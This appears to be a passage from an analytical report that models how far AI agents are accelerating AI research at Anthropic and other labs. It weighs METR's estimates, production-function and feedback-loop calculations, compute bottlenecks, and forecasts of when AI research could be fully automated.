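The policy's wording supports Cotra on one point, because Anthropic only has to *expect* a doubling, and the cause only has to be *plausibly* AI. A company that waits for proof that it has crossed such a threshold will respond late, since each estimate needs months of data and several models. On this reading, an estimate of about two, with AI as the probable main cause, is enough to act on.

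Commercial interests make the companies' own statements harder to interpret, because they can lead companies to either overstate or understate their progress. Fast progress impresses customers and investors. Two days after OpenAI's September report, its finance chief published *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), an essay that presents the company's research progress as the foundation of its business. But reporting an acceleration above a threshold may lead to stricter precautions and more attention from regulators, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose risks it might otherwise play down. We therefore can't correct for commercial interests by assuming that every published figure is too high.

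Some of the necessary checks would reveal little about how to build a better model. OpenAI could publish how often its classifier agrees with researchers and how many outcomes it can't determine. Anthropic could publish the growth in its experiment compute as a ratio, without saying how many chips it has or what it runs on them. It could also let a second evaluator see the unredacted evidence and estimate AI's share of the acceleration without knowing METR's answer.

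## From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, and its staff guess that they work about 12 times faster. METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast. These numbers can differ so much because a large gain in coding, or even in all of a researcher's work, may speed up model improvement much less.

The bottleneck formula from the first section explains part of the difference. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). When half the work becomes eight times faster, the whole becomes about 1.8 times faster. The unchanged half then takes 89% of the new total time, so a further eightfold speedup of the faster half would raise the overall speedup only from 1.8 to 2.0.

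### What eight times the code is worth

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but Anthropic's engineers evidently didn't. If they had spent half their time coding in 2024 and still needed the same amount of code for each experiment, their code output would have less than doubled, because the other half of their work would have limited it. But output rose eightfold, so either they now write much more code per experiment or much of the new code is worth little.

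Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that the eightfold figure plausibly implies an uplift of more than two for each researcher. In the simplest version of the argument, a researcher's output *Y* depends on code *X* and all other work *Z*:

$$Y = X^{a}Z^{1-a}$$

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas production function. The exponent *a* is the share of time researchers spent on code before they had agents. If that share was one half, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

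The Cobb–Douglas form fixes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case. It is below 1 when the two kinds of work need each other and above 1 when one can readily replace the other. The value of σ hardly affects the answer, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly.

| σ | Coding speedup needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's speedup |
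|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers with fast agents spend less of their time coding, so agents must have made coding 23 times faster for researchers to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the day coding, and a speedup of about five times is enough. The overall gain is about the same in both cases because the larger speedup applies to a smaller part of the job.

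The result depends much more on whether useful code output really rose eightfold, which even Anthropic doubts. If half of today's lines add nothing, useful code has risen fourfold and the researcher's output has doubled. If three quarters add nothing, the researcher is only 1.4 times as productive. Some of that waste is likely, but the model also leaves out any help agents give with reading, planning or analysis. An uplift of about two in the spring of 2026 is therefore a reasonable estimate from the code figures, though they don't rule out an uplift of 1.5 or three.

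### Working back from a doubled pace

Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting from METR's estimate that progress has doubled and asking how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become.

Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find compute multipliers, improvements that give the same capability for less training compute. The two multiply together, so their growth rates add. Let *f* be the share of past growth that came from research. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate while total progress doubles, compute multipliers have to grow *m* times as fast as before, where

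$$fm + (1-f) = 2, \qquad m = 1 + \frac{1}{f}$$

*m* is 2.5 if research supplied two thirds of past growth and 3 if it supplied half. Cotra widens the range to 2–3, because the doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute are equally important, so the rate of research is proportional to the square root of each. If compute grows only as it did before, making research *m* times as fast takes *m*² times as much labor, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much.

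The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies offset this by hiring and by buying more chips. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, but hiring doesn't speed up with it. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift is perhaps ten, though it could plausibly be much higher or lower. This is close to the 12 that staff reported.

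Cotra compares tenfold labor in this sense to a bubble in which a researcher experiences ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would usually add less, because they get in one another's way and have to wait for the same results, so ten people rarely do ten times the work of one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

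The square comes entirely from assuming equal weights. If labor has exponent λ, the required uplift is *m* to the power 1/λ. The table below omits the allowance for harder ideas.

| Labor's exponent λ | Research 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 15.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which labor's exponent is 0.55 and compute's is 0.45. That small change from equal weights lowers the 9 to 7.4. A labor exponent of 0.4 would raise the 9 to almost 16. Nobody has measured labor's exponent well enough to choose between these values.

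The starting estimate matters at least as much. With other companies' models included, METR estimates that progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that increase, research would need to be only 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast. Squaring that gives a labor uplift of 2.2 to 2.7, about what Kwa's model gives for the spring. Extra compute for experiments would also lower the required labor uplift. If Anthropic gave its researchers 2.5 times as much compute as they would otherwise have had, they would need only 2.5 times the labor, not 6.3, to make research 2.5 times as fast. Cotra is right that researchers must have sped up by more than progress did, but tenfold is near the upper end of what the public evidence supports.

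### When gains compound

A doubled pace would be much more important if it led to a tripled one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI systems could keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Better models make research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better models. The strength of this loop is a product of three numbers:

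$$G = r \times e \times c$$

Here *r* is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. It is low if ideas quickly get harder to find. The variable *e* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and *c* is how many points models gain when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. Acceleration sustains itself if *G* is greater than 1.

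In their rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. They estimate *c* at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points have to triple research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

The gain so far appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. Even if AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive by the spring of 2026, as they said, the gain would be about 9% per point, which gives a *G* of about 0.56.

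A loop weaker than 1 still speeds up progress. Each gain leads to another 0.56 times as large, then another 0.31 times as large, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. In the long run, progress would level off at about 2.3 times its pace without the feedback. A doubled pace is therefore not in itself evidence of a runaway process. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a similar distinction with a "reproduction number" like the one for epidemics. An AI research system can pass the critical value before anyone sees an acceleration, and rapid progress can also occur below it.

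The inputs are too uncertain to tell whether *G* is above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year if post-training and other improvements are counted. If research effort triples each year, that estimate would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point, below the 9% already observed. But the 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate their own speedup and labor is only part of research effort. If labor and compute are weighted equally, quadrupling labor only doubles research effort, which reduces the 9% to about 4% per point. Depending on these choices, *G* could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues expect *e* to be rising, since newer models help researchers much more than early ones did.

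In older industries such as agriculture and semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers. Forethought argues that AI software, by contrast, has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has had to grow. This difference would matter most once AI does all the research. Doubling the software's efficiency would then let a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, and if that more than doubled efficiency again, progress would accelerate. Forethought thinks this could produce dramatically better systems within months, even without more computing power.

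### More ideas than chips

Forethought names that fixed amount of computing power as a major obstacle, since agents could propose far more experiments than the chips could run.

How serious this is depends again on the elasticity of substitution, this time between labor and experiment compute. If the two start with equal weight, the rate of research is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

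where *L* is labor and *E* is experiment compute, each measured relative to its starting level. At σ = 1, this becomes the square-root rule that Cotra uses. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labor and no more chips.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

An elasticity of 1 is fairly hard to distinguish from an elasticity of 2 when labor increases tenfold. If labor increases a hundredfold, research speeds up tenfold with an elasticity of 1 and thirtyfold with an elasticity of 2. Data from today's companies may therefore be of little use for predicting what happens after full automation.

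At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labor could more than double the rate of research. On Cotra's assumptions, research supplied only half to two thirds of past progress, so overall progress could become at most 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. METR's estimate of about two times would then be hard to explain unless experiment compute had also grown faster than before, as Tadepalli suspects.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but the two versions of their model gave conflicting results. One difficulty, according to Cunningham and colleagues, is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with commercial models. A team short of chips can run more tiny experiments if a tiny model is a good guide to a large one. But if each test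 has to use, say, a hundredth of the compute of the main training run, experiments need more compute with every generation, and clever researchers can do little about it.

### The tasks left to people

Under the bottleneck formula, automating 90% of the work can make research at most 10 times as fast, and automating 99% can make it at most 100 times as fast. Automating the last few tasks can therefore speed up research more than automating all the earlier ones, and those last tasks are likely to need the research judgment that agents still lack.

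Progress might then come in spurts if AI can improve only some parts of training. For example, if the chips that run a training program are working at 50% of their maximum efficiency, agents could rapidly improve the kernels until training was twice as fast, but better kernels couldn't speed it up any further. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, as with kernels, and least with new model designs. In their models, a burst of progress on one component ends when another becomes the bottleneck, unless AI starts to improve that one too.

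The acceleration could also be real but narrow. AI systems might get much better at mathematics, software and optimizing algorithms while improving slowly at work that is hard to check. Benchmarks of well-specified tasks would then show an enormous acceleration, but there would be much less in most of the economy. Narrow progress could still become broad if, for instance, an automated researcher found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

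### Forecasts of full automation

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, makes the most detailed public forecasts of when AI will take over AI research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected.

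By August, the group preferred to forecast from coding uplift, because it is unclear what time horizon would be long enough to replace an engineer. The simplest version in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, has three inputs: today's uplift *u*, the time *d* in which *u* − 1 doubles, and the uplift of an Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo put at 20. The wait is then

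$$d \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimates a twofold uplift and a doubling time of five months, which gives a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. After also weighing other methods, the three forecasters gave median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

METR's report on Anthropic then changed their minds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret it as showing that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

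| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run their full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026 | February 2027 |

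The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's staff reports, and all of them extend trends that are at most a couple of years old. The results also depend heavily on the estimate of today's uplift. If Cotra's tenfold labor uplift also held for coding, the August formula would predict an Automated Coder five months after November, in April 2027 instead of May 2028. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

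The group's full model adds the effect of automation on later progress, which is why it gives the earliest date. That date moves later if the acceleration was only 1.2-fold in May, because that implies slower growth than in most of the runs that reach 1.7 in November. The filtering also has to rely on unusual runs, since in August even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues took the surprise as a reason to expect faster progress, which is reasonable, but it could also mean that the 1.7 is too high or that the model has a structural mistake. They could not reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

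Kwa's simpler timelines model gives a much later date. It has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, so the two forecasts share a basic approach. Kwa published the result in February, nine months before METR's report on Anthropic, and used a different milestone. Still, the comparison shows that similar equations with different inputs can move the date by five years.

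Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and AI experts had mostly underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Given this record, a forecast of late 2027 from people close to the industry is worth taking seriously, but there is a good chance it is a year or more early.

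### Why progress might slow, and the replies

Cunningham and colleagues cite limited compute as one of the main reasons to doubt that an acceleration would last. It limits experiments and may also limit how useful good algorithms are. There is evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm gives no benefit until a company has enough training compute to use it, so even a brilliant automated researcher would have to wait for new data centers.

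People who expect faster progress can reply that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because companies kept scaling up. If chips were scarce, researchers would look for algorithms that work well with fewer of them. Research that makes training more efficient also partly eases the compute shortage, because each experiment then needs less. And better models bring in revenue to buy more chips. These replies are plausible, but revenue adds compute slowly, since building a data center takes far longer than writing a program. Local opposition can also stop construction. Developers canceled at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

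Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the best evidence against an imminent limit, because METR saw non-public data on Anthropic's compute. But outsiders can't check the redacted analysis behind the finding, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Slow experiments would be a problem even with unlimited chips. If a large training run takes three months, thinking ten times faster about its results doesn't make the run end sooner. The AI Futures Project partly accepted this point in August, when it changed its model so that software improvements take effect only after a new training run. According to Lifland and colleagues, the change lowered the model's estimated chance of a very fast takeoff. The usual reply is that researchers can learn most of what they need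 from short runs on small models, but this is true only to the extent that small runs predict large ones.

The remaining objection is that agents may lack judgment. If they produce a thousand experiments but can't tell which results matter, people have to sort through them, and the bottleneck moves from writing code to reading results. The best reply is an internal Anthropic comparison, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is real progress on something other than coding, though choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding which project to pursue.

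In METR (2026), two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, list several ways an acceleration could stall, including shortages of data, chips or experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration, even though their rough calibration put the feedback below the self-sustaining level. METR's later estimate for Anthropic makes such an acceleration more likely.

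Politics could slow progress before any technical limit does. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. But Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry in September to slow the improvement of its models. If companies did slow down, the forecast could miss even if the forecasters were right about the feedback.

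Without such a slowdown, measurements should soon distinguish the rival accounts. If the feedback is weak, Anthropic's pace of progress should level off at about twice its old rate. If it is strong, the pace should keep rising through 2027, even after correcting for growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simple way to learn about the chip shortage in the meantime. A company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little, agents that do researchers' work will also add little until the company buys more chips.
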